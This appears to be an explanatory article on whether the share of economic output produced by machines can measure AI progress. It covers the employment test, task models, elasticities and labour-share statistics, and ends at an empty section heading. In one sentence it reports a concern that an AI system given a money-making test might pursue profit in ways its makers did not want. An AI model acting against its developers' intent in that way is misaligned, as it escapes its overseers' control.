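# The share of economic output produced by machines as a measure of AI progress

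## What the measure is and where the idea comes from

The machine share of output is the share of an economy's output produced by machines rather than people. Economists have long tracked similar measures, mostly to study wages and inequality. Its use as a measure of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is newer and less precise. The idea is that if AI systems take on more of the work people do, they should produce more of the economy's output, so a rising share would indicate progress.

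Part of the measure's appeal is that it avoids some weaknesses of tests. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The result is a yes or a no, and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, thought that machines had all but passed already. A blog post, *Beyond the Turing Test*, suggests asking instead whether AI can "hold down a job". A share of output puts that question on a continuous scale, and might be 12% one year and 14% the next. It also measures translation and bricklaying in a common unit, money, which no exam could do. Developers can raise a benchmark score by training a model on the benchmark's questions, or on thousands like them, without making the model much more useful, but to raise a share of output they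 would have to find customers. The economist Robin Hanson trusted this sort of figure enough to offer bets on it, including one in *AI Boom Bet Offers* that computer hardware's share of the American economy would stay small.

Different people use "the share produced by machines" to mean the share of income that goes to people who own machines, the share of income attributable to AI alone, the share of tasks machines do, or the share of tasks they could do. Within a single firm, the largest of these can easily be twenty times the smallest.

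### Output, income and tasks

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added across an economy. A firm's value added is its sales minus the cost of the goods and services it buys from other firms to produce them. A bakery that sells $500,000 of bread in a year and spends $200,000 on flour, electricity and other supplies has value added of $300,000. Subtracting the supplies keeps statisticians from counting the flour twice, once when the mill sells it and again in the price of the bread.

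Apart from what governments take in taxes on production, all value added becomes somebody's income. The labour share is the part that pays people for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, software, buildings and other assets. In practice the capital share is whatever remains after wages, so it includes pure profit. If the bakery is the only one in town and charges more because of it, the extra money counts as capital income even though the ovens produce no more. A self-employed baker's takings pay for both her labour and her oven, so statisticians have to split them by some rule of thumb.

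A task is a piece of work small enough to hand over whole, such as threshing grain or checking an invoice. Economic models of automation treat production as a long list of tasks, and automation as the transfer of tasks from people to machines. The economists Jones and Tonetti regard AI as the latest form of this centuries-old process. In their examples, a combine harvester replaced dozens of people threshing by hand, software and simple robots took over most of the work of lift operators and typists, and industrial robots now do the spot-welding in car plants.

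Jobs are made up of many tasks, so counting the jobs machines can do gives a different result from counting the tasks they can do. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, gives the example of a radiologist. Software may read a mammogram better than she does, but O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists twenty-six other tasks for her job, including comforting a worried patient. He and two colleagues looked at 950 occupations and found many in which machine learning could do some of the tasks, but none in which it could do them all. A count of fully automatable jobs would therefore have been zero, while a count of automatable tasks would have been much higher. Those ratings predate ChatGPT, but the two methods give different counts regardless of when the ratings were made.

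### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known early statement of the economic standard for AI. Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, had already argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil, and that people ought to welcome this. His 2005 article in AI Magazine, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, claimed that real human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. He therefore proposed to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". The Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies, later reprinted the passage. In the same issue of AI Magazine, Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test,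 Then What?*, also looked for alternatives to the Turing test that would do more to help researchers make progress.

Nilsson took his jobs from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 job titles, according to his 2008 slides for a Stanford class, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. He printed a sample of 22, including computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, financial examiner, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. A system that could do all 22 jobs would have to handle physical work and treat people tactfully as well as work with text. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that this was far too difficult, and his answer was, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

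The breadth of the list is its main strength, because no single trick will let a machine do all 1,500 jobs. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted Nilsson's statement as a "pragmatic" goal because they thought human intelligence too varied to measure comprehensively and in fine detail. They contrasted this goal with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion but could not apply its skill to anything else without extensive reprogramming.

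A society might still pass the employment test by working through the list of jobs with 1,500 special-purpose machines, none of them general. The combine harvester and the welding robot are machines of this kind. Nilsson argued for building general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than building one special device at a time. Yet his fraction rises by the same amount whether a general-purpose system learns a new job or an engineer builds a machine that can do only that job. This is a serious gap in a measure of *general* capability, and it affects every descendant of the employment test.

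Nilsson's fraction also counts jobs that machines *could* do, and doesn't measure how much they produce. His first wording left this slightly open, but he clarified it further on, as *What is AGI?* (2013) points out. That paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In the amended version, a job counts if we have the capability to automate it, whether or not anybody has done so. Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will probably vanish anyway, as making buggy whips did, and a job that nobody does any more adds nothing to output.

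To check a capability that nobody is using, MIRI suggested drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and writing a vocational exam for each, modelled on the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. It ranked passing these exams as harder than making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earning a university degree, and conceded that the test was a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

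Using exams, though, removes one of the measure's original attractions, which was that it didn't depend on tests that developers can train models to pass. Measuring what machines actually earn or produce makes exams unnecessary, but the figure then depends on whether anyone has bought the machines and put them to work. It is hard to see how one number could avoid both problems.

### AGI as economically valuable work

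Later definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) adopted the economic standard along with its tension. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" refers to ability, and economic value only determines which abilities count.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reviews this definition and eight others. It supports the charter's focus on what a system can do rather than how it does it, and sees economic value as a potential yardstick, but raises two objections. First, some of what people mean by intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. It may show up indirectly in the sale of novels or the careers of successful chief executives, but it is unclear whether such traces cover the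 whole of intelligence. Second, a system produces economic value only once somebody uses it, and legal, ethical or social obstacles may keep a capable system idle. The paper concludes that a definition of AGI should "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", so a system that could substitute for labour would qualify even if it had not yet replaced any workers.

OpenAI's definition repeats Nilsson's amendment but sets a higher standard, requiring machines to outperform people rather than do jobs *acceptably*. A program that proofreads about as well as a mediocre proofreader would meet Nilsson's standard but not OpenAI's. Morris and colleagues replaced the single standard with several levels. A "Competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. They thought OpenAI's threshold was closest to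 "Virtuoso". They also made physical work optional, and took OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company did not have physical work in mind either. Leaving out physical work removes dishwasher and roofer's helper from the list of jobs, and excluding work that machines do badly raises their measured share.

Suleyman's own proposal measures money more directly, giving an AI system $100,000 and some months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues liked that the task was complex and took many steps, but they found it narrower than OpenAI's definition and worried that a system aiming only at profit might pursue it in ways its makers did not want. The test is also less useful as a gauge because its only results are pass and fail.

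### Four quantities in one firm

A hypothetical firm has value added of $1 million. It pays $650,000 in wages, and the remaining $350,000 goes to capital, including $30,000 to AI software that the firm owns. The firm's work consists of ten tasks. The software does six of them and could do eight.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | $350,000 of capital income out of $1 million | 35% |
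| AI income share | $30,000 of income from AI out of $1 million | 3% |
| Share of tasks automated | 6 tasks out of 10 | 60% |
| Share of tasks automatable | 8 tasks out of 10 | 80% |

All four figures are correct, and one could publish any of them as the share of this firm's work that machines do, but they change after different events. If a developer releases a model that can handle a ninth task, the share of tasks automatable rises to 90% that day, while the other three stay the same until the firm acts.

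The capital share is too broad because it includes the return on the firm's building and any pure profit. The AI income share is narrower, but it is sensitive to arrangements that have nothing to do with technology. If the firm rents the software for $30,000 a year instead of owning it, the fee counts as a bought-in service. The firm's value added drops to $970,000 and its AI income share drops to zero, even though the software still does the same six tasks. The $30,000 becomes part of the software company's sales, and whatever part of it that company pays to engineers is labour income. An estimate called AI GDP, which treats AI as if it were a separate country trading with the human economy, is one attempt to combine these pieces. AI that firms build themselves is not much easier to track. *Counting AI*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, explains that accounting rules class most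 spending on in-house models, datasets and prompt libraries as a running cost, so it never enters the recorded stock of capital.

The task shares don't depend on prices, but they have other weaknesses. The table counts all ten tasks equally. If the six automated tasks used to take only a fifth of the staff's hours, weighting by hours would give 20% instead of the table's 60%. A share of tasks also doesn't measure volume. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, therefore separates the share of tasks that AI could perform from the number of "digital workers" available to perform them. A program that can do eight tasks in ten has the same task share whether there is computing power for a hundred copies or a hundred million, but the economic difference is enormous.

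The list of tasks also changes over time. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, observes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did before. Brynjolfsson gives the example of bookshops. Robot cashiers would have automated a task on the list, but Amazon changed how people find and buy books, so much of the old list no longer applied. He also imagines Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, building machines that do all the work of his day, from herding sheep to bloodletting the sick. The share of ancient Greek tasks automated would be 100%, but living standards would still be far below modern ones, because most of the value created since then has come from goods and services that did not exist then.

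Anyone who wants to track a task share over decades therefore has to either keep a fixed list of tasks, which gradually becomes obsolete, or update it. Updating the list can lower the share even when the software has lost no ability. If the firm in the example takes on two new tasks that only people can do, its share of tasks automated falls from 60% to 50%.

### Output that people and machines make together

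Better data would not solve the problem of how to divide output between machines and the people who use them. Suppose a man moves 5 cubic metres of earth a day with a shovel and 200 with an excavator, and the excavator moves none without a driver. Removing the excavator would reduce the total by 195 cubic metres, while removing the driver would reduce it by all 200. If each is credited with the amount that would be lost without it, their contributions add up to 395 cubic metres, nearly twice the amount of earth moved.

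The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, makes the figures add up by averaging what each party adds over every order in which they could arrive. The driver adds 5 if he comes first and 200 if he comes second, for an average of 102.5. The excavator adds 0 if it comes first and 195 if it comes second, for an average of 97.5, which brings the total to 200. The split is nearly even because the rule shares the gains from working together equally. Another reasonable rule would give a different split, and no fact about the digging determines which rule is right.

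National accounts divide income between labor and capital without trying to determine how much of the output each caused. Suppose a driver and an excavator do a day's work with value added of $1,000, of which the driver gets $300 and the excavator's owner $700. The capital share is 70%. If drivers become scarce and the wage doubles to $600 while the price of the job stays the same, the capital share falls to 40%, even though the same driver and machine have moved the same amount of earth.

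In economic theory, each input in a competitive market earns what one more unit of it would add to output. Under constant returns to scale (double all the inputs and output doubles), these payments add up to the whole output. But what one more excavator would add differs from what all excavators together make possible. Where machines are cheap and plentiful, one more adds little and earns its owner little, even if work would stop without any of them. Some of what machines make possible also goes into wages. Brynjolfsson notes that an employer will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, and that the median wage for an hour's work has grown more than tenfold since 1820. He credits much of that growth to technology that extended what workers could do.

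A lawyer who has a language model draft a contract and then corrects it is in the same position as the excavator driver. The accounts record her salary as labour income and the subscription fee as a sale by the company that runs the model. Neither figure measures how much of the contract she or the model wrote.

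## Theory: why the income share of machines can stay flat while automation advances

A rise in the excavator driver's wage lowered the capital share even though the machine worked as well as before. Similarly, machines across a whole economy can take over more tasks and get better at all of them while the share of income going to their owners stays flat or falls.

Economists study cases like this with task models. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) traces these models to work by Joseph Zeira in 1998 and by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in 2018. Its own version builds on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019).

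### The task model

Production requires a fixed list of tasks. People can do all of them, but machines can do only some. Within a single task, their work is interchangeable, so firms use whichever is cheaper. If a clerk earns $20 an hour and checks 10 invoices an hour, each invoice costs $2 to check. If software costs $30 an hour to run and checks 60 invoices an hour, each costs 50 cents, so the firm uses the software. The share of tasks automated, β, is the fraction of tasks that machines do.

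Swapping one task for another is much harder. A restaurant that has lost its cooks can't make up for it by checking more invoices. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can make such swaps. If σ is 0.5 and one task doubles in price relative to another, firms cut their relative use of it by only about 30%, so it takes up a larger share of their spending. Whenever σ is below 1, spending shifts towards the tasks that have become scarcer and more expensive.

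Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed, even though nobody entered data into spreadsheets in 1900, by defining tasks broadly and treating new methods as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor steered by GPS. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version with truly new tasks, but it made the model much more complicated while giving many of the same predictions, so they left it for later research.

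### Deriving the capital share

The algebra is easiest in a special case from the paper's appendix. This case assumes that machines are equally good at every task they can do and cannot do the rest, while people are equally good at every task. K is the total task output that all machines could produce in a day, and L is the same for people. A chip that does twice as much work counts as two chips, so K rises both when firms buy more machines and when the machines improve.

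Machine capacity, spread evenly over the tasks that machines do, gives K/β units of each. Human capacity gives L/(1 − β) units of each remaining task. Dividing the one by the other gives x, the output of a typical machine task relative to a typical human task:

x = (K/L) × (1 − β)/β

The definition of σ means that the relative price of the machine task is x^(−1/σ). Relative spending is price times quantity, or x^((σ−1)/σ). That is for one task of each kind, and there are β/(1 − β) machine tasks for every human task. Multiplying by this number and collecting terms gives the income of machines relative to the income of people:

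capital share / labour share = (β/(1 − β))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ is below 1, the exponent on K/L is negative, so better or more plentiful machines lower the capital share, while automating more tasks raises it.

With σ = 0.5, the ratio of capital income to labor income is the square of β/(1 − β), divided by K/L. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and have twice the capacity of people, so K/L is 2. The ratio is then 1/2, and the capital share is one third. If machines become nine times as productive at the tasks they already do, K/L rises to 18. The price of each machine task falls so far that the capital share drops to about 5%. Total output rises by only 42%, because the other half of the tasks still depends on the same people.

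Next, engineers automate half of the remaining tasks, raising β to 0.75. The ratio becomes 9/18, and the capital share returns to one third. Output nearly triples in this step. If K/L then rises another ninefold to 162 and β rises to 0.9, the ratio is 81/162 and the capital share is again one third.

Over the whole sequence, the machines' capacity grows 81-fold and output grows 25-fold, while the share of tasks left to people falls from half to a tenth. The capital share is the same at the end of each round, so someone who checked it only then would conclude that nothing had happened. Between rounds, machine income collapses just as the machines make their largest advance. Wages also rise 25-fold, since the same number of people still earn two thirds of output.

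### What σ does to the result

The exact cancellation depends on the numbers in the example. Here is the capital share for the same three stages of progress under other values of σ:

| Share of tasks automated (β) | Machine capacity relative to human capacity (K/L) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 59% |
| 75% | 18 | 4% | 33% | 75% | 88% |
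| 90% | 162 | 1% | 33% | 90% | 97% |

So the same history of automation could make the capital share fall, stay flat or rise, depending on σ. Without knowing σ, an observer can't use the share to infer how far automation has advanced.

At σ = 1 prices fall exactly as fast as quantities rise, so K/L drops out of the formula and the capital share equals β, which would make it an ideal gauge. This is how Zeira's model works, as Aghion, Jones and Jones describe it. Income per person in the model grows at g/(1 − α), where α is the capital share and g is the growth rate of technology. If technology improves by 1% a year, income grows by 1.5% a year when the capital share is one third and by 4% when it is three quarters. Automation has been going on since the industrial revolution, so both growth and the capital share should have been climbing for two centuries. But the economist Nicholas Kaldor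 pointed out in 1961 that both are fairly stable over time, which was a good description of the United States for most of the twentieth century.

When σ is above 1, spending moves towards whatever is plentiful. Better machines and wider automation then both raise the capital share, which approaches 100% long before machines can do every task. No single task is essential in this case. Jones and Tonetti note that when σ is 1 or above, making just one task infinitely productive would make output infinite, which is one reason they find such values implausible.

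They assume σ = 0.3. Among the studies they cite, Gechert and colleagues survey many earlier estimates and argue for 0.3 on average, Young gets 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval get 0.5 to 0.7. All of these measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. That includes shifting tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. The evidence for a value below 1 seems fairly strong for past machines. It is less certain that the value would stay below 1 in an economy full of AI systems that can switch between kinds of work, and the table shows how much depends on this.

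### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

The same mechanism works between industries, where economists have known about it for much longer. Suppose everybody in a town buys one lamp and one haircut a month, and each takes an hour of work, so each accounts for half of spending. Then the lamp factory becomes ten times as productive, while a haircut still takes an hour. A lamp now costs a tenth as much as a haircut, but people still buy one of each, so haircuts rise to 91% of spending.

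William Baumol described this pattern, known as Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. As Aghion, Jones and Jones summarise it, industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of GDP, while those with slow growth, such as many services, expand. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

Farming is one of the most mechanised industries, and Jones and Tonetti put the capital share within American agriculture at about 66% in 2021. But successfully mechanising an industry tends to reduce its weight in the economy, so its high capital share counts for less in the national figure. Computers' share of American income has likewise fallen since 2000, even though chips kept improving.

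Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back total output because doing more of other tasks can't make up for them. To show how much weak links limit output, they consider machines that become infinitely productive at some tasks and no better at the rest. If the improved tasks now account for a fraction s of GDP, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of GDP, so with σ = 0.5 infinitely good software would raise output by about 2%. Cognitive work that can be done remotely might be a third of GDP. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5, and by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3.

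In this thought experiment, as the output of the infinitely productive tasks grows without limit, its price falls faster than its quantity rises. The tasks' share of income therefore goes to zero, even though machines do a third of the economy's work.

### Why the two forces might cancel

Better machines lower the capital share, and wider automation raises it. These effects have roughly balanced for so long partly because each task goes to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. As machine capacity grows, machine work becomes cheaper relative to wages, so more tasks become worth automating. That additional automation pushes the capital share back up.

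Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that this can produce a balanced growth path, with steady economic growth and a constant capital share, even though automation is far from complete. In the fullest version of their model, automation itself results from innovation. Charles Jones and Tonetti built on that model and tried to measure how strong each force has been in practice. They estimate that the share of tasks automated in American private business rose from about a third in 1950 to about four fifths in 2023, while the capital share rose only from 35% to 42%. They also estimate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the capital share would have fallen almost to zero.

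The finding that two large forces cancel out is not very robust, because it depends on an estimate of how fast firms automated tasks, which came from querying a language model. On the baseline estimate, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half as high, that minimum gap falls to 0.1 points, which leaves almost no downward force on the machines' share to offset the upward force from automation. The numbers may also change, according to the draft.

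The two economists go on to simulate the future under three assumptions about the hardest tasks:

- If machines can eventually do everything, the capital share climbs to 100% and growth explodes.
- If 3% of tasks stay with people for ever, the capital share eventually falls to zero and growth slows to the rate at which people improve.
- If the tasks left to people dwindle towards nothing without ever quite running out, the capital share stays at around 36%.

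In this last case the long-run capital share is 1/(μ(1 − σ)), where μ describes how steeply the machines' advantage drops off towards the hardest tasks. (With the paper's listed μ of 3.46, the formula gives 41% rather than 36%.) Because the formula does not include β, once an economy is near this path, its capital share depends on μ and σ and cannot be used to infer how much of the work machines have taken over.

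Growth figures would not help much in telling the three futures apart either. When the model continues the historical pattern of private business, growth follows almost the same path in all three for the next 75 years.

### When machines can do all the work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale, Acemoglu's co-author in 2018, assumes that AI systems will become able to do every kind of valuable work given enough computing power, or "compute", and that compute will grow without limit. For physical work, he counts energy as part of compute and assumes that the systems can control whatever hardware they need. People may still do some work that AI systems could do, because compute used for one task is not available for another.

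He divides work into two kinds. A task is a *bottleneck* if, when the amount of it stays fixed, either output can't keep growing or the task's price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Work is *supplementary* if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and, with some self-mockery, academic economics as examples.

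AI eventually takes on every bottleneck task, even those people are relatively best at. This differs from trade, where small countries keep the tasks they are relatively best at when they trade with large ones. If people kept one bottleneck task to themselves, the output of that task would stay fixed while everything else expanded with compute, and its price would rise until it was worth diverting compute to it. Some supplementary work may stay with people, but only because it pays too little to justify using compute on it.

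This puts a ceiling on wages. If it takes $40 of compute to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, no firm will pay a bookkeeper more than $40 an hour. Under Restrepo's assumptions the price of compute settles at a constant level, so the ceiling stops rising while output goes on growing with compute. He shows that total wages end up at least as high as before AI, provided that other resources such as land are not scarce. The labour share nonetheless goes to zero. It can't exceed

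human compute / (human compute + machine compute)

where human compute is the amount of computing power it would take to replace everybody's work.

He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers today. Eight billion brains would perform roughly 10^26 to 10^28, so total computing capacity would have to grow between a hundred thousand and ten million times to match them. Raising the machine share from 1% to 99% would take only a little over thirteen doublings of compute. These figures can't be used to predict when the transition will happen, because brain operations are a crude stand-in for the compute AI would need for a given job, and the calculation applies only once AI can do everything.

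Restrepo's model and Jones and Tonetti's model of permanent weak links reach opposite results through the same mechanism. In these models, people end up with all the income if there are 3% of essential tasks that only people can ever do, and with none of it if machines can do those tasks too, even at great expense. Whether the machine share goes to 0% or 100% therefore depends on whether AI will ever be able to do work such as running a kindergarten class or sitting with a dementia patient through a bad night, two of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades.

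### Work that people want from people

Restrepo answers the objection that some work needs a human touch by arguing that enough compute can make up for its absence. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a system as good as the best therapists were available at any hour and never got tired. He accepts that such a system might need too much compute to be worth running, but he doesn't concede that replacing the therapist is impossible.

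There are goods for which this reply doesn't work, because a person's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. People who pay to hear a human pianist don't get what they paid for from a robot that plays identically. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, calls such goods "human-intrinsic" and shows that even a weak taste for them could keep the labour share high. His example scores a consumer's well-being as

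10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human-made ones. Machines can provide up to 10 points of well-being and people at most 1, so this is a consumer who could live very happily without any human-made goods at all.

If L stays at 1 while K grows, people earn 9% of income at K = 1, 52% at K = 5 and 99% at K = 10. The machine share drops from 91% to 1% because machines have become so productive. Each extra machine-made good is worth less to someone who already has many of them, and beyond a certain point its value falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles.

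Trammell thinks standard models make it too hard for machines' income share to stay flat as automation advances. They usually treat everything produced as a single "output" that people can either consume or turn into new machines, so human work can stay scarce only if building machines also continues to require it. They also usually assume that people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they become, which rules out a shift towards luxuries such as live music.

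Still, he expects the labour share to go to zero, or near it, and offers several reasons, which he admits vary in rigour. Natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets will stay scarce, just as human performances will. Mining alone is 1.2% of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%. Some machine-made goods keep their value however many there are, because buyers want to have more of them than their rivals do. Military equipment is one example, and advertising and cybersecurity may be others. And some people, such as a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible, could spend any amount on machines without running out of uses for them.

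Becoming richer doesn't give people more time. Enjoying something made by people usually takes hours or attention that could go to something else, and people give up more by spending their time this way as the machine-made alternatives improve. Trammell writes that he would pay *not* to watch most films, even most of those he would somewhat enjoy. He thinks rich people who prefer self-driving taxis would turn down a human driver even if the ride were free.

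Trammell draws one argument from history. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and that most spending would then go to songs. Spending on songs stayed small, largely because people invented things that no number of horses could replace. Trammell makes the same point with Coca-Cola, whose share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today as new drinks appeared. He also cites Hubmer's work on recent American data. Richer people spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to make, and machines have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both facts should have raised the labour share, but it fell because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

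The analogies are weaker than they look because people made the cars and smartphones that kept songs from dominating spending. Those goods reduced songs' share but supported the labour share. No economy has yet reached the point where human involvement is the only thing people can offer that machines can't, so how consumers would behave then is unknown. Trammell concedes that people spend more on watching humans play chess than on watching computers, which play far better. If such tastes were widespread, the machine share could stop at, for example, 60% even if machines could do everything, and any later changes would reflect what people like to buy.

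### Gradual or sudden

How machines' share of output would change on the way to full automation depends largely on whether compute or algorithms are the main constraint, two cases that Restrepo distinguishes. If compute is the constraint, firms still leave many tasks to people that AI systems can already do. They automate these tasks gradually as computing capacity grows, and wages move smoothly. If algorithms are the constraint, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as a system can do it. Wages then change abruptly. People whose skills are still needed earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as a system can do the last of their tasks.

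Restrepo tracks wages through these transitions, not income shares, but the simple formula gives the shares. When capacity is short, firms extend machines to new tasks until machine work and human work cost the same. That makes x equal to 1, and the formula reduces to a capital share of exactly β, whatever σ is. The capital share then accurately measures automation. It is 10% if machines do 10% of tasks and 50% if they do half.

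When machines are limited by the range of tasks they can do rather than by their capacity, their share of income can stay near zero until they can do more than 90% of tasks. If σ = 0.5 and machines have 10,000 times the capacity of people, their share is 0.01% when they can do half of all tasks and 0.8% when they can do 90%. It reaches about half when they can do 99% of tasks, and 99% when they can do 99.9%. With σ closer to 1, the rise would spread over more of the range, and at σ = 1 the share would again equal β, the fraction of tasks machines can do.

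In real economies, machines are presumably scarce in some kinds of work and incapable of others. The capital share alone can't separate the two. The formula gives a share of about 1% both for an economy where machines have barely arrived and do one task in a hundred, and for one where they are superabundant and do nine tasks in ten.

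## Income paid to labour, capital and computers

Workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.0% of what those businesses produced in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary data in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This is the lowest labour share in a series that goes back to 1947. The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and was still 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). It has fallen about 11 points since then, compared with about 2 points in the previous forty years.

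Most of the other 47% goes to capital. If these figures measured automation, it would have advanced little between 1960 and 2000 and a great deal afterwards. Yet computers spread through offices and robots through car plants in the earlier period.

The labour share is even harder to interpret over shorter periods. It falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than output per hour and prices combined. In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 4.0% and output per hour at 2.1%, but the prices of what businesses produced rose at 7.0%. The share therefore fell, but it would have risen if prices had been stable.

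Revisions are also large compared with the changes people want to detect. For the first quarter of 2026, Hiring Lab (2026) reported a labour share of 54.1%, and Phillips later reported 53.7%. The cost and price indices in the November release imply about 54.0%. For the second quarter, the bureau published 52.8%, but the same indices now imply about 53.4%. That revision is about two thirds as large as the decline over the past year.

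### What moves the labour share besides automation

The bureau's series leaves out farms, government, non-profit institutions and households, and the businesses it covers produce about 76% of GDP. Other definitions give very different labour shares. Jones and Tonetti put the capital share for private business at 42% in 2023, which leaves 58% for labour. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, puts labour at about two thirds of national income. The Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* gives a capital share of at most 31.7% of net income, which leaves at least 68% for labour. Using the capital share as the machine share could therefore give almost any figure between 32% and 47%, depending on the definition.

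Some of the disagreement is about the self-employed. The bureau assumes that they earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same sector, and counts the rest of their income as capital income. If a dentist with her own practice doubles her takings without working longer, nearly all the extra money counts as capital income, even if she earned it by being a better dentist. According to Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*, Elsby, Hobijn and Sahin attributed a third of the apparent decline to this method. After correcting for it, they still found a drop of just over 4 percentage points between 1948–87 and 2010–12. Two of the bureau's economists, Giandrea and Sprague, have published evidence against the criticism. The Tax Foundation points out that proprietors' income has been a fairly stable share of the total since the late 1980s, so splitting it in any fixed proportion changes the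 level of the labour share but can't explain the recent trend.

Depreciation also affects the labour share. Suppose a firm has value added of $100, pays $60 in wages, and spends $10 replacing worn-out equipment. Its labour share is 60% before subtracting depreciation and 67% after. Software and computers wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings, so a shift towards them lowers the gross labour share even if owners end up no richer. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948* claims that depreciation and the treatment of the self-employed account for the entire decline in the bureau's series. But subtracting depreciation is probably a mistake when measuring what machines produce, because the income that covers a machine's wear is part of what the machine produced.

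The measured labour share depends heavily on how the accounts treat intellectual property. A software company might have sales of $100 and a wage bill of $80, including $20 for writing programs that it will use for years. If the accounts treat that $20 as a running cost, value added is $100 and the labour share is 80%. If they treat it as an investment, they also count the $20 of software as output, so value added rises to $120 while wages stay at $80, and the labour share falls to 67%. American statisticians made this change for software in 1999 and for research and development in 2013, and revised the earlier figures to match. In a 2020 paper, Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng argued that the treatment of intellectual property explains the whole long-run decline in the American labour share.

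The 2025 revision of the international accounting standard also recognises data as a produced asset, as Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary paper on measuring AI. Countries that adopt the rule will record more output and more capital income even if automation has not increased.

Housing affects measures that cover the whole economy because rent is capital income, and statisticians add an estimate of the rent that homeowners would otherwise pay. Matthew Rognlie argued in 2015 that housing accounts for nearly all of the long-run rise in capital's share of net income in large rich countries. Restricting housing construction can push up rents and raise capital's share of GDP, which could be mistaken for the effect of automation. Housing can't explain much of the fall in the bureau's series, however, because that series excludes owner-occupied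 homes.

Market power may be the hardest of these causes to separate from technology, because pure profit counts as capital income. Simcha Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020) estimated what American firms would need to pay for their capital at a normal rate of return. Between 1984 and 2014 this amount fell as a share of income, as did labour's share, while the share going to pure profit rose. David Autor and colleagues found in 2020 that much of the fall in the labour share came from sales moving to "superstar" firms that already had low labour shares, while the share in a typical firm changed much less. Technology could be the reason those firms grew, but their profits would still depend on how few rivals they had as well as how good their machines were.

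Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) lists weaker unions and the move of manufacturing jobs abroad as long-standing causes of the fall in workers' share, and automation and possibly AI as more recent ones.

### Acemoglu and Restrepo's decomposition

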